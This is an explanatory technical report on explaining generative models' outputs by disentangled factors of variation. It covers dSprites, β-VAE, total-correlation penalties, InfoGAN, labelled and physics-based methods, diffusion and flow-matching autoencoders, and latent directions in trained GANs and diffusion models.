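# Explaining what generative models produce through disentangled factors

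## What it means to explain an output by its factors

A generative model is a computer model trained on examples to produce new images, sounds or texts. A person can explain one of its outputs using either the individual numbers that go into or come out of the model, or a few properties that people could name, such as the shape, size and rotation of a drawn object. These properties are called factors, short for factors of variation, because they vary from one example to the next. Explaining an output by its factors requires finding the numbers inside the model that control each factor.

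*dSprites* is a dataset of white shapes on a black background that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published to test how well models recover known factors. One image shows a heart at four fifths of full size, turned by about 90 degrees, a quarter of the way across the canvas and about halfway down. The image measures 64 by 64 pixels, so a list of 4,096 values, each black or white, describes it completely. Five values also describe it completely: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position.

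The short description loses no information because a program drew every image from those five values. It used every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. (The dataset's own page counts colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white.) Researchers call factors like these ground-truth factors because the makers of the dataset set their values, and photographs don't come with such values.

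### Generators, encoders and latent coordinates

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones that resemble them, whereas a classifier takes an image and returns a label. Researchers have built many methods for explaining classifiers, but knowing why a classifier returned the label "heart" does not automatically tell us why a generative model drew a heart.

A generative model makes its output with a generator, a function x = g(z) that takes a list of numbers z and returns an output x, in this case 4,096 pixel values. To make a new image, one draws z at random, usually from a normal distribution, and computes g(z).

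Each number in the list z is called a latent coordinate because it does not appear in the data. Training alone determines what it does. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) gave a model trained on the dSprites shapes ten latent coordinates, twice as many as there are factors. None of the ten is guaranteed to correspond to size or rotation. Changing one coordinate may move the heart, enlarge it and alter its outline all at once.

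An encoder works in the opposite direction. It is a function z = f(x) that takes an image and returns latent coordinates, which lets us explain an image whose z is unknown. Many encoders return a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the mean is usually used as the value.

The main families of generative model combine these parts differently. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a generator together so that the generator can rebuild each image from its coordinates. A constraint keeps those coordinates close to a known distribution. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated outputs from real examples, and in its basic form it has no encoder. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

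### Why raw variables are not enough

A raw variable is a pixel, a sound sample, a token (a word or piece of a word) or an unprocessed noise value, none of which means much to a person on its own. A generator's inputs and outputs are both raw variables. An image generator, for example, takes in noise values, along with the tokens of a prompt if text steers it, and produces pixels.

Classifier decisions are often explained by giving each input pixel a relevance score. One way to compute these scores is with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Suppose someone scores the pixels of the generated heart in the same way. Making the heart one step larger turns some pixels along its rim from black to white. Rotating the heart or replacing it with an ellipse also changes pixels along the rim. The scores are concentrated on the rim in each case, and the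 score on a single rim pixel is one number that can't separate size from shape. All the pixels together do determine the size, but the person looking at the scores has to work it out.

Noise values are even harder to interpret. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from one noise value per pixel, and nobody has a name for what any one of them does. Prompt tokens are a partial exception, since a word like "small" names a factor. But a high score for the word "heart" doesn't show whether the word affected only the heart's outline or also its size, and a prompt leaves most properties of an image unmentioned.

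Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, notes that flipping a light switch in a video filmed indoors changes every pixel, but changes only one entry in a description that has an entry for "lights on". Higgins and colleagues tested how well different descriptions of images reveal their factors. They drew pairs of dSprites images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others, averaged the differences within the pairs, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the shared factor. The classifier was right every time when given the true factor values and 45.75 per cent of the time when given raw pixels. This is only indirect support for explaining a generator's output by its factors, because the test compares descriptions of images and involves no relevance scores on a generator.

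Even when the factors are known, someone has to decide which of them to explain. Schneider (2024), in the survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, notes that a classifier's label is a single decision containing between one bit and a few dozen, while a generated artefact contains thousands or millions of bits and involves "a multitude of decisions", one for each aspect. The question "why this image?" therefore has no single answer, though "why is the heart large?" may have one. Schneider considers it nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons behind every detail, and describes two ways to choose what to explain. The user can ask about a particular property, or the system can select properties by some criterion, such as how surprising they are. The survey mostly leaves out how to evaluate explanations, so it does not establish which way serves people better. A list of factors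 makes either choice manageable, because the heart image has only five factors to ask about, compared with 4,096 pixels.

### Two definitions of disentangled

This kind of explanation assumes that the latent coordinates keep the factors separate. A representation (the list of coordinates that stands for an image) is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates, and entangled otherwise. Definitions differ on whether a factor may have a group of coordinates or must have just one.

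An image arises from light sources, object shapes and surface materials that interact in complicated ways, so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes a good representation as one that separates these sources again. The paper distinguishes this disentangled representation from an invariant one, which drops whatever is irrelevant to the task. A disentangled representation keeps as much information as possible and separates it by factor, because it is often hard to know beforehand which properties will matter. The distinction is important for explanation because a representation that has dropped size cannot be used to explain why the heart is large.

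The β-VAE paper attributes a sharper version to that review, in which a single latent coordinate is sensitive to changes in a single factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. This one-coordinate-per-factor reading is the easiest to use, since each name goes with one number. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes a less strict version, in which a simple transformation recovers the factor and ideally depends on only a few elements of the representation.

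The strict reading allows only one coordinate per factor, which can be too restrictive for a factor like rotation. After a full turn the heart is back where it started, but a coordinate that grew steadily with the angle would be at the far end of its range. Two coordinates, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, avoid this jump. The model that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites learned roughly this arrangement, with one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation, which counts as a defect on the strict reading.

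*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement through transformations of the world instead of through a list of factors. Its example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. Each kind of change leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Together the changes form a group, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. This group splits into three independent subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

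Write w for a state of the world, b(w) for its image, and F(w) = f(b(w)) for the coordinates that the encoder returns. Suppose that the group of transformations splits as G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. The representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets three requirements:

1. Every transformation g in G also acts on the latent coordinates.
2. For every g and w, g·F(w) = F(g·w). Moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same coordinates as encoding first and then applying the matching change to the coordinates.
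3. The coordinates divide into parts, Z = Z₁ × … × Zₙ, such that Gᵢ changes Zᵢ and leaves every other part as it was.

Each part Zᵢ may contain any number of coordinates, so one part can hold both the cosine and sine of an angle. A stricter variant also requires every transformation to act linearly, multiplying the coordinates in its part by a matrix. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) addresses how to measure and learn this variant.

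The definition also rules out some separations. Rotations of a solid object about its three axes cannot each have a separate part, because they are not independent. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another leaves the object in a different orientation from the same two turns in reverse order. All three kinds of rotation therefore belong in one part, which can still be separate from the part for colour.

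The definition does not specify which split to use. Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out that a group may split in several ways, some of which mix position with colour, and they leave the search for a useful split to later work. They suggest that an agent could find one by acting on the world and noting what stays the same. A 2019 reply makes a stronger claim in its title, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*. This gap matters for explanation because a representation could satisfy all three requirements for a split whose parts no person would name.

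Trained models satisfy the definition only approximately. On images of the grid, a VAE variant learned coordinates close to scaled copies of horizontal position, vertical position and colour. Each kind of change moved its own coordinate, but the coordinates did not capture the circular structure, in which an object leaving on the right comes back on the left.

### Latent traversals

The usual way to find out what a coordinate does is a latent traversal, a row of outputs in which one coordinate changes step by step while the others stay fixed. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) pass a seed image through the encoder to get its coordinates, set one coordinate to a series of values between −3 and 3, and run the generator at each value. This range covers nearly all values drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a GAN, a random z can replace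 the encoded seed image. Each picture in the row is the result of an intervention, meaning that someone set a coordinate to a chosen value and observed the output.

With a heart in the centre as the seed, traversals of two ideally disentangled coordinates and one entangled coordinate might look like this:

| Coordinate changed | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | heart at far left | heart left of centre | heart in centre | heart right of centre | heart at far right |
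| Size | smallest heart | small heart | medium heart | large heart | largest heart |
| Entangled | small ellipse at far left | small ellipse left of centre | medium heart in centre | large heart right of centre | large heart at far right |

Real traversals can be messier than the last row. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates. Over much of the range, a small step moved the dot slightly, but at certain points the dot jumped, and some pictures near those points contained two dots. A β-VAE, which is trained with a different weight on the constraint on the coordinates, used only two coordinates, and the dot moved smoothly.

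On a coloured version of dSprites, a modified β-VAE with ten coordinates used one each for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three for colour. The remaining two coordinates had no effect on the output. The same method gave less tidy results on pictures of chairs. Each traversal changed one or a few recognisable features, such as viewing angle or leg style, and the authors remark that it is unclear what the coordinates should correspond to.

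A traversal tests the generator directly, but it starts from a single seed image. A coordinate that changes only the size of a heart near the centre might do something else to an ellipse near the edge. People also usually judge the result by eye.

### Three conditions for an explanation

Suppose a model generates an image of a heart, and someone says the heart is large because one latent coordinate has a high value. This explanation is good only if the coordinates separate the factors, the generator's output depends on the coordinates in the way the explanation claims, and a person can understand it. A model can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

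Separation is easiest to check on data like dSprites, where one can compare coordinates with known factor values. Higgins and colleagues write that coordinates are "not guaranteed" to align with factors that people find intuitive, though they found such alignment to be very common. Dittadi (2022) notes in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that experimental studies of disentanglement on images have largely used toy datasets. A list of coordinates can also hide incomplete separation. In the dSprites model, the two rotation coordinates went through one cycle per full turn for a heart, two for an ellipse and four for a square, matching each shape's symmetry, so one could not read the angle from them without knowing the shape.

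Whether an output depends on a coordinate is a fact about the generator, so a good result for the encoder does not establish it. The β-VAE coordinates scored 99.23 per cent on the test with pairs of images, almost as high as the true factor values, but that test uses only the encoder's output. In principle, an encoder could record size accurately in a coordinate that has no effect on the generator's output, and an explanation that cited this coordinate would be false. Interventions such as traversals can check whether changing the coordinate changes the output. Schneider calls the general requirement faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should reflect how the model arrived at its output. The survey treats plausibility as a separate requirement, meaning that the audience finds the explanation understandable and compelling, which can happen even when the explanation is false.

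Separated factors are not always easy to understand. Whitney imagines a model of stock prices whose best single coordinate blends public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. The blend might be the most independent axis of variation in the data, but a person would still find three separate coordinates easier to follow. Using photographs of celebrities, Higgins and colleagues found a coordinate that ran from an elderly man at one end to a younger woman at the other. The change is easy to see, but describing it takes two names, age and gender. An explanation that used this coordinate to account for a face's youth would leave out that it also changes gender.

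## Training a model so that its coordinates separate factors

The training objective partly determines whether latent coordinates separate factors. Many methods start with the objective of a standard generative model and add or reweight a term so that separate coordinates score better, which requires no information about what the factors are. Other methods use labels, which are recorded values of a factor for each training image.

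### The VAE objective and β-VAE's heavier penalty

For each image x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder returns a probability distribution q(z|x), and training draws the coordinates z from it. This distribution is normal, with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate. The generator turns the drawn coordinates into a distribution over images, p(x|z), centred on g(z). Training maximises this quantity, averaged over the images:

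E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the generator rebuilds x closely. It is usually a negative squared error or a negative cross-entropy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q(z|x) and the prior p(z), the distribution from which one draws z to make new images. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The whole quantity is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to x.

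With a standard normal prior, coordinate j adds ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1) to the penalty. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing, but it carries no information about x. A coordinate that places an image at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Greater precision therefore increases the penalty, and a coordinate is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty.

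β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

This change often helps, as in the dSprites results above, but it isn't obvious why penalizing all coordinates more heavily would lead a model to encode size in one coordinate and position in another.

### Penalising only the total correlation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for an explanation by splitting the penalty. Let q(z) be the distribution of coordinates that one gets by picking a training image at random and encoding it. Averaged over the training images, the penalty is the sum of three parts:

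- the information about x, I(z; x), which is how much the coordinates reveal about which image went into the encoder;
- the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)), which is how far the d coordinates are from being independent of each other;
- the mismatch with the prior, the sum of KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)) over the coordinates, which is how far each coordinate's own distribution is from its prior.

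Total correlation compares how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur if the coordinates were independent. Suppose half the training images show a heart and half an ellipse, and two coordinates both record the shape, with 0 for a heart and 1 for an ellipse. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. Each coordinate on its own is a fair bit, so if the two were independent, all four pairs would occur a quarter of the time. The total correlation is

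½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

If the second coordinate instead records size, and half the objects of each shape are large, all four pairs of values occur equally often and the total correlation is zero. If the prior gives each coordinate's two values equal probability, there is no mismatch in either case, and the penalties in bits are as follows.

| What the two coordinates record | Information about x | Total correlation | VAE penalty | β-VAE penalty, β = 6 | Penalty with a weight of 6 on total correlation only |
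|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape twice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Shape and size | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Raising β increases the penalty on both descriptions by the same amount, even though one of them wastes a coordinate. Raising only the weight on the total correlation increases the penalty on the wasteful description alone. The information term keeps its ordinary weight because a generator needs information about x to rebuild it, and an explanation needs coordinates that carry information about the factors.

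FactorVAE, introduced in Kim and Mnih's *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), subtracts γ times the total correlation from the VAE objective. β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, weights the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts of the VAE's KL term at a weight of 1. The objectives are the same when γ = β − 1, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently. Computing it exactly requires q(z), which depends on the entire dataset. FactorVAE trains an extra network to distinguish the encoder's lists of coordinates from lists whose entries come from separate draws. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each small batch of images, which is biased but needs no extra network.

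Chen and colleagues tested the idea on dSprites and on computer-generated faces. As β rose, β-TCVAE separated the known factors better than β-VAE and remained a better model of the data. Removing the information penalty altogether made no significant difference, which supports their claim that the total correlation is the important term. However, researchers have disagreed about whether more or less information about x helps to separate factors, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the role of the information penalty as controversial.

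β-VAE's loss of reconstruction quality also follows from the split. Suppose that encoding one bit about an object's size would improve the reconstruction by 4 bits per image. At β = 6, that bit adds 6 bits to β-VAE's penalty, so leaving it out lowers the total loss. The generator then draws objects of some average size, and nobody could use the model to explain why a particular heart is large. If the weight applies only to total correlation, the same information adds 1 bit to the penalty, and the model keeps it. Kim and Mnih name the loss of reconstruction quality as a drawback of β-VAE, and report that FactorVAE reaches higher disentanglement scores at the same reconstruction quality.

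FactorVAE doesn't always separate the factors. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports that on Isaac3D, a dataset of rendered scenes, some FactorVAE coordinates each affected several factors. A variant with discrete coordinates gave more stable control, though the MPI3D dataset remained difficult for it.

### Why the coordinates line up with factors

Independence alone can't explain why a coordinate would match a single factor. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) gives an example with two independent coordinates, one for the colour of a wall and one for the colour of a floor, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that each change both colours. The new coordinates are still independent because the rotation doesn't change the joint distribution, so the total correlation is zero before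 and after.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the VAE objective in its general form also keeps the same value if the encoder's output is rotated and the generator undoes the rotation, so it doesn't favor coordinates that separate factors over rotated ones that mix them. In their example, a face model could replace its coordinate for viewing angle with 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × skin brightness + 0.61 × hair length, change the other two coordinates to match, and reconstruct every face just as well.

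Their explanation is that people build VAEs with an encoder that adds noise to each coordinate separately, with its own standard deviation and no correlation between coordinates. Researchers presumably chose this design for computational convenience, hence "by accident" in the title. Because the noise lies along the axes, the axes are no longer interchangeable.

In trained VAEs, some coordinates are usually almost pure noise, and the generator ignores them, like the two unused coordinates in the coloured dSprites model. The others usually have little noise, and for these the penalty depends on the noise mainly through −log σⱼ. Fixing the penalty therefore fixes the product of their standard deviations, but training can still vary how the noise is divided among the coordinates and how the axes are oriented. It arrives at the division and orientation that damage the reconstruction least.

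Suppose that, near one image, a unit of movement changes the pixels by 4, a unit of rotation changes them by 1, and the two pixel changes are perpendicular (as lists of numbers, their inner product is zero). Let the two standard deviations have a product of 0.01. If each factor has its own coordinate, the best choice is 0.05 for movement and 0.2 for rotation, and the expected squared error from noise is

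4² × 0.05² + 1² × 0.2² = 0.08.

If the axes lie at 45 degrees instead, a unit along either one changes the pixels by √8.5. The best choice is then 0.1 for both, and the error is

8.5 × 0.1² + 8.5 × 0.1² = 0.17.

The separated coordinates cause less than half the error because the model can put most of the noise where it does the least harm. More generally, Rolínek and colleagues show that minimising this error favours a generator in which small changes to different coordinates produce perpendicular changes in the output. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method, similarly describes data by perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) notes that research on VAEs attributes their ability to separate factors to this uncorrelated noise.

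However, PCA-like directions are not always factors. If movement and rotation both changed the pixels by 4 in the example, the error would be 0.32 at every angle, so no choice of axes would be better than another. If two factors change the pixels in overlapping ways, perpendicular directions will mix them. The mechanism explains why VAEs often separate factors without anyone naming them, but a proof discussed later in the report shows that no training method can guarantee this separation without further assumptions or information.

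### InfoGAN's mutual-information term

A GAN in its basic form has no encoder whose coordinates one could penalise. InfoGAN, a variant from 2016, instead divides the generator's input into a short code c, which should control recognisable properties, and noise n, which supplies the remaining detail. The generator computes x = g(c, n), and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Liu, Saerbeck and Dauwels (2019), in *Affine Disentangled GAN for Interpretable and Robust AV Perception*, write out the objective, which in this notation is

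E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(g(c, n)))] − λ I(c; g(c, n)).

Training adjusts D to increase this expression and g to decrease it. The expression without its last term is the ordinary GAN objective. The mutual information I(c; g(c, n)) measures how much the generated image reveals about the code, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the generator's output could depend only on the noise and not on c.

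Since the mutual information is hard to compute, InfoGAN uses a lower bound. A recognition network Q estimates the code from a generated image. The bound is H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)], where H(c) is the entropy of the code, or its average information content. For a code with ten equally likely values, the entropy is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. If Q always identifies the value, the image reveals all 3.32 bits. If Q can only narrow it down to two equally likely values, the bound falls to 2.32 bits.

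β-VAE penalizes the information that the encoder's coordinates carry about the input, while InfoGAN rewards information about the code c in the generated output. InfoGAN therefore directly encourages the output to depend on c, which an explanation of that output requires. However, its network Q recovers only c and not the noise, so InfoGAN can't easily reconstruct an existing image exactly.

High mutual information between the code and the image also doesn't show that each entry of the code controls one factor. If the generator rotated the code before using it, Q could learn to undo the rotation, and the image would contain just as much information about the code. Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE consistently separated known factors better than InfoGAN.

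Zhu and colleagues looked for a difference between the original and rotated coordinates that a model could detect without labels. In the wall-and-floor example, they generated images step by step along an axis, used a pretrained image network to measure how different each image looked from the one before, and added up the differences. The total reached local minima when the axes matched the two colours. Building on this kind of regularity, they then trained a GAN with a mask that limits each coordinate's influence to part of the image and an additional loss that encourages each coordinate to make a simple, easily recognised change. Neither the mask nor the loss uses factor labels, but both rely on the assumption that the factors people care about are local or visually simple.

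### Labels and other known information

Labels remove the ambiguity directly. In semi-supervised training, only some images or factors have labels. The usual approach is to add a loss term that penalises the difference between a chosen coordinate and its label wherever one exists. Rotating the coordinates would then increase the loss because, for example, the size coordinate would no longer match the size labels.

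In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) developed Aux-VAE for scientific data in which researchers know some, but not all, of the physical factors behind each image. The model gives each labelled factor its own coordinate and leaves the other coordinates free. For a labelled factor with value u, it replaces the usual prior with a normal distribution with mean u and variance 1/N, where N is the number of training images. With 10,000 images, a coordinate that misses its label by 0.1 adds 50 to the penalty. Further terms penalise correlations between a labelled factor and the other coordinates. These include correlations between powers of their values, which can reveal some curved relationships. The free coordinates may remain entangled with each other, which helps the model rebuild the image.

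One test of Aux-VAE used simulated telescope images of galaxies that varied in brightness, radius, two kinds of stretching from gravity, and blur. Each factor's score was its largest correlation with any one coordinate divided by the sum of its correlations with all of them, so a perfect match scores 1. With labels for all five factors, Aux-VAE scored 0.88, an earlier method with the same labels scored 0.65, and β-VAE, which used no labels, scored 0.48. With labels for radius and stretching only, Aux-VAE scored 0.94 on those factors. On dSprites, Aux-VAE scored 0.83, the earlier method 0.39, and β-VAE 0.26.

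The comparison gives Aux-VAE an advantage, because its training directly penalises the kind of correlation that the score measures, while β-VAE has no labels to learn from. The generated images are more useful evidence for explanation. Changing the coordinates for radius and stretching changed the galaxies as expected when those factors had labels. But when only brightness and blur had labels, adding noise to the free coordinates greatly altered the images, so an explanation that listed only the labelled factors would leave out much of what determined the output.

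*Affine Disentangled GAN* obtains similar information without anyone labelling the images. In Liu and colleagues' method, a program rotates or stretches a handwritten digit by a known amount. The encoder estimates a transformation matrix M₁ for the original image and M₂ for the altered one, and training encourages M₂M₁⁻¹ to match the program's transformation. If the program turns a digit by 20 degrees, the coordinate for its angle should increase by the equivalent of 20 degrees. The group-based definition of disentanglement requires something similar.

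After training, the coordinate increased linearly with the rotation angle, apart from a small disturbance around zero that Liu and colleagues attribute to differences in handwriting. Changing the coordinate also rotated the generated digits. The constraint on rotations fixes only differences in angle, so it doesn't determine which orientation counts as zero. The paper's headline accuracy of more than 98 per cent, on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, measures a classifier's decisions, not how well the coordinate explains a generated image.

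Researchers can use known physics to fix the meaning of the coordinates before training. *Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity* (Tsao, Chaney and Veveakis, 2026) describes LatentPDE, whose coordinates are the coefficients and source terms of an assumed physical equation, such as one for how a substance drifts and spreads. A fixed equation solver replaces the learned generator. Training compares the solver's output with measurements, so the encoder needs no labelled coefficients.

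Tsao and colleagues report errors up to 73 per cent lower than those of the next-best method on simulated data with measurements at 5 per cent of locations. The errors measure how well the model reconstructs the whole field. Some coefficients could still be wrong, since sparse measurements may fit more than one set of coefficients. The explanation also depends on choosing the correct equation.

### Sequences, flow matching and diffusion

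Many recent methods use diffusion models, which produce sharper outputs than VAEs but don't naturally have a short list of coordinates. A diffusion autoencoder adds one by using an encoder to summarise each example as a few vectors, each of which is a group of coordinates. The diffusion model uses these vectors as guidance while it removes noise. The output can also depend on the starting noise.

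*DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to video, audio and other sequences, without labels. The encoder produces one static vector for the whole sequence and a separate dynamic vector for each moment. In a video of someone talking, the static vector should describe the face and the dynamic vectors its movements. Earlier methods for sequences often balance several loss terms, but DiffSDA uses only the ordinary denoising loss and relies on the model's structure to separate the factors. The static vector is the same at every moment, so it can't represent changes, and the dynamic vectors are small, so they have little room to store a face. DiffSDA also allows the two kinds of vector to depend on each other, which improved the quality of generated sequences by 13 per cent.

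Zisling and colleagues tested control of the output by combining the static vector of one video with the dynamic vectors of another. They then measured how far selected points on the face or body were from where the copied movement should have put them. On VoxCeleb, a collection of videos of people speaking, the average distance was 2.79, compared with 4.71 and 10.96 for two earlier methods. They tested the encoder on recordings of speech by trying to identify speakers from the vectors. The error rate was 4.43 per cent with static vectors and 46.72 per cent with dynamic ones, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the dynamic vectors contained almost no information about who was speaking.

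This separates two broad groups of factors, but not the individual factors in each group. When the researchers ran PCA on the static vectors after training, they found directions for more masculine or feminine appearance, skin tone and blurriness. A person still had to look at the generated videos and name each direction.

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, aim for one vector per factor, also without labels in training. Flow matching is related to diffusion, and its network learns the direction from noise to data. Let n be a sample of noise and a be an image compressed by a pretrained network. Training picks a random point (1 − t)n + ta on the straight line between them and teaches the flow-matching network to predict the velocity a − n. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1.

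A second encoder extracts 20 factor vectors from the image. The network uses them through cross-attention, which lets each location in the image draw on the vectors most relevant to it. The network can predict the right velocity without the vectors playing different roles, so Chi and colleagues divide the velocity at each location among the vectors, in shares that add up to 1. An additional loss penalises the squared cosine similarity between these parts, which is large when two vectors account for the velocity in the same places.

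This loss suits some factors better than others. Every part is the same velocity multiplied by a different set of shares, so two parts can be dissimilar only if they cover different areas. Wall colour and floor colour affect different areas, but the size and shape of one object change many of the same pixels. The reported gains are nevertheless consistent. On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered scenes with seven known factors, adding the loss raised the DCI disentanglement score (1 is best) from 0.637 to 0.710. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler mechanism lowered it to 0.440, so how the vectors enter the network seems to matter more than the loss.

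Chi and colleagues also changed the output by replacing one of an image's factor vectors with the matching vector from another image. In the examples they show, wall colour or object shape changed while the other properties stayed the same. Increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 30 on MPI3D-toy raised the disentanglement score from 0.649 to 0.757, but information about each factor became less concentrated, which suggests that some factors were spread across several vectors. An explanation that uses such a factor would have to cite all of its vectors.

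### Identical models with different coordinates

In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained the same small diffusion autoencoder 25 times, changing only the random seed. They used Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered images that each show an object in a coloured room. By the end of training, the models reconstructed images about equally well, but their coordinates separated the factors to very different degrees.

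Some models quickly learned to rebuild images. Their reconstruction was near its best after 576,000 of the 3 million images seen in training, when their coordinates still separated the factors poorly. Other models improved more gradually on both measures and ended with better separation. Rasal and colleagues suspect that skip connections in the denoising network, which carry fine detail past its central layers, may have let the models that learned quickly rebuild images without relying much on the factor vectors. Removing these connections improved separation but made reconstruction much worse.

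The SteeringDRL method keeps the shortcut but starts with it almost closed, and training can open it later. Training also starts with a limited range of noise levels, which widens over the first 32,000 steps, and uses no factor labels. With ten vectors on Shapes3D, SteeringDRL had an average disentanglement score of 0.926, compared with 0.828 for EncDiff, an earlier diffusion autoencoder. Changing only how EncDiff's loss weights different noise levels gave 0.932, so the gain in the average doesn't require the full method. SteeringDRL's clearer benefit is consistency, since the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.099 with EncDiff to 0.043.

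Variation of this size makes small differences between published methods hard to interpret. The table gives average DCI disentanglement scores from the two 2026 papers. SteeringDRL, flow matching and Rasal and colleagues' EncDiff runs all use 20 vectors.

| Method | Source of the figures | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | Chi and colleagues | 0.161 | 0.611 | 0.240 |
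| β-TCVAE | Chi and colleagues | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |
| EncDiff | Chi and colleagues | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| EncDiff | Rasal and colleagues | 0.258 | 0.916 | 0.670 |
| Flow matching | Chi and colleagues | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |
| SteeringDRL | Rasal and colleagues | 0.624 | 0.954 | 0.690 |

The improvement over the older VAEs is large on all three datasets. But EncDiff's two scores on Shapes3D differ by 0.053, which is more than the gap between flow matching and SteeringDRL on the same data. The two newest methods differ clearly only on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars.

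The split into two kinds of run was also less clear in larger models, where the ordinary version tended to learn reconstruction first. A model can reconstruct well even when its coordinates are poorly separated, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to explain its outputs. Scores that measure separation require known factor values, even when training does not, so they can't be used to choose the best of 25 runs on ordinary photographs.

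## Finding factors in a generator that is already trained

Most developers train a generator only to produce good outputs. To explain those outputs afterwards, researchers have to leave the generator as it is and look for factors in its latent coordinates or in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute. A factor may not match any single coordinate, so researchers often look for a fixed combination of coordinates, called a direction, that changes one property of the output when they move along it.

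### Directions in a latent space

GANSpace (2020) finds directions without labels. It feeds a GAN many random inputs, records the activations of an early layer, and uses PCA to find the directions along which those activations vary most. Moving along one of these directions produces a latent traversal, and a person then looks at the pictures and names what changed.

As with VAEs, the directions PCA finds do not always correspond to single factors. If nearly all the bearded faces that a GAN produces are male, beard and gender vary together, and PCA may return one direction for both. PCA also ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so a factor that changes the activations only slightly can rank too low to be noticed.

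InterFaceGAN (2019) uses labels instead. A classifier marks each generated face as bearded or not, and the method then fits a flat boundary between the latent coordinates of the two groups. The direction for beards is perpendicular to this boundary, as Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) explain in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. If n is the unit vector in that direction, g(z + rn) is the same face with more beard as r grows. The classifier is used only to find the direction, which explains a property of the generated face and not the classifier's decision.

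Correlated attributes are a problem here too. If the directions for "bearded" and "male" have an inner product of 0.6, a step of length 1 towards "bearded" also moves the face 0.6 towards "male". Subtracting 0.6 times the "male" direction cancels this movement, but the step then goes only 0.64 towards "bearded". The correction also requires gender labels, so it can't remove the influence of a property that nobody labelled.

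Diffusion models lack a short list z, but many of them remove noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy image, processes it at a narrow bottleneck and expands it again. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), Kwon and colleagues edited images by changing the activations of this bottleneck. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, give the rule for one denoising step:

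xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ P(xₜ, Δh) + D(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the noisy image at time t, αₜ₋₁ is a fixed number that depends on the noise level, and Δh is the change to the bottleneck. P is the network's current estimate of the finished image, and D is the noise that should remain for the next step. Δh affects only P. For a description such as "smiling", training adjusts Δh so that the edited image better matches the text, as scored by the image-text network CLIP. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the pixels.

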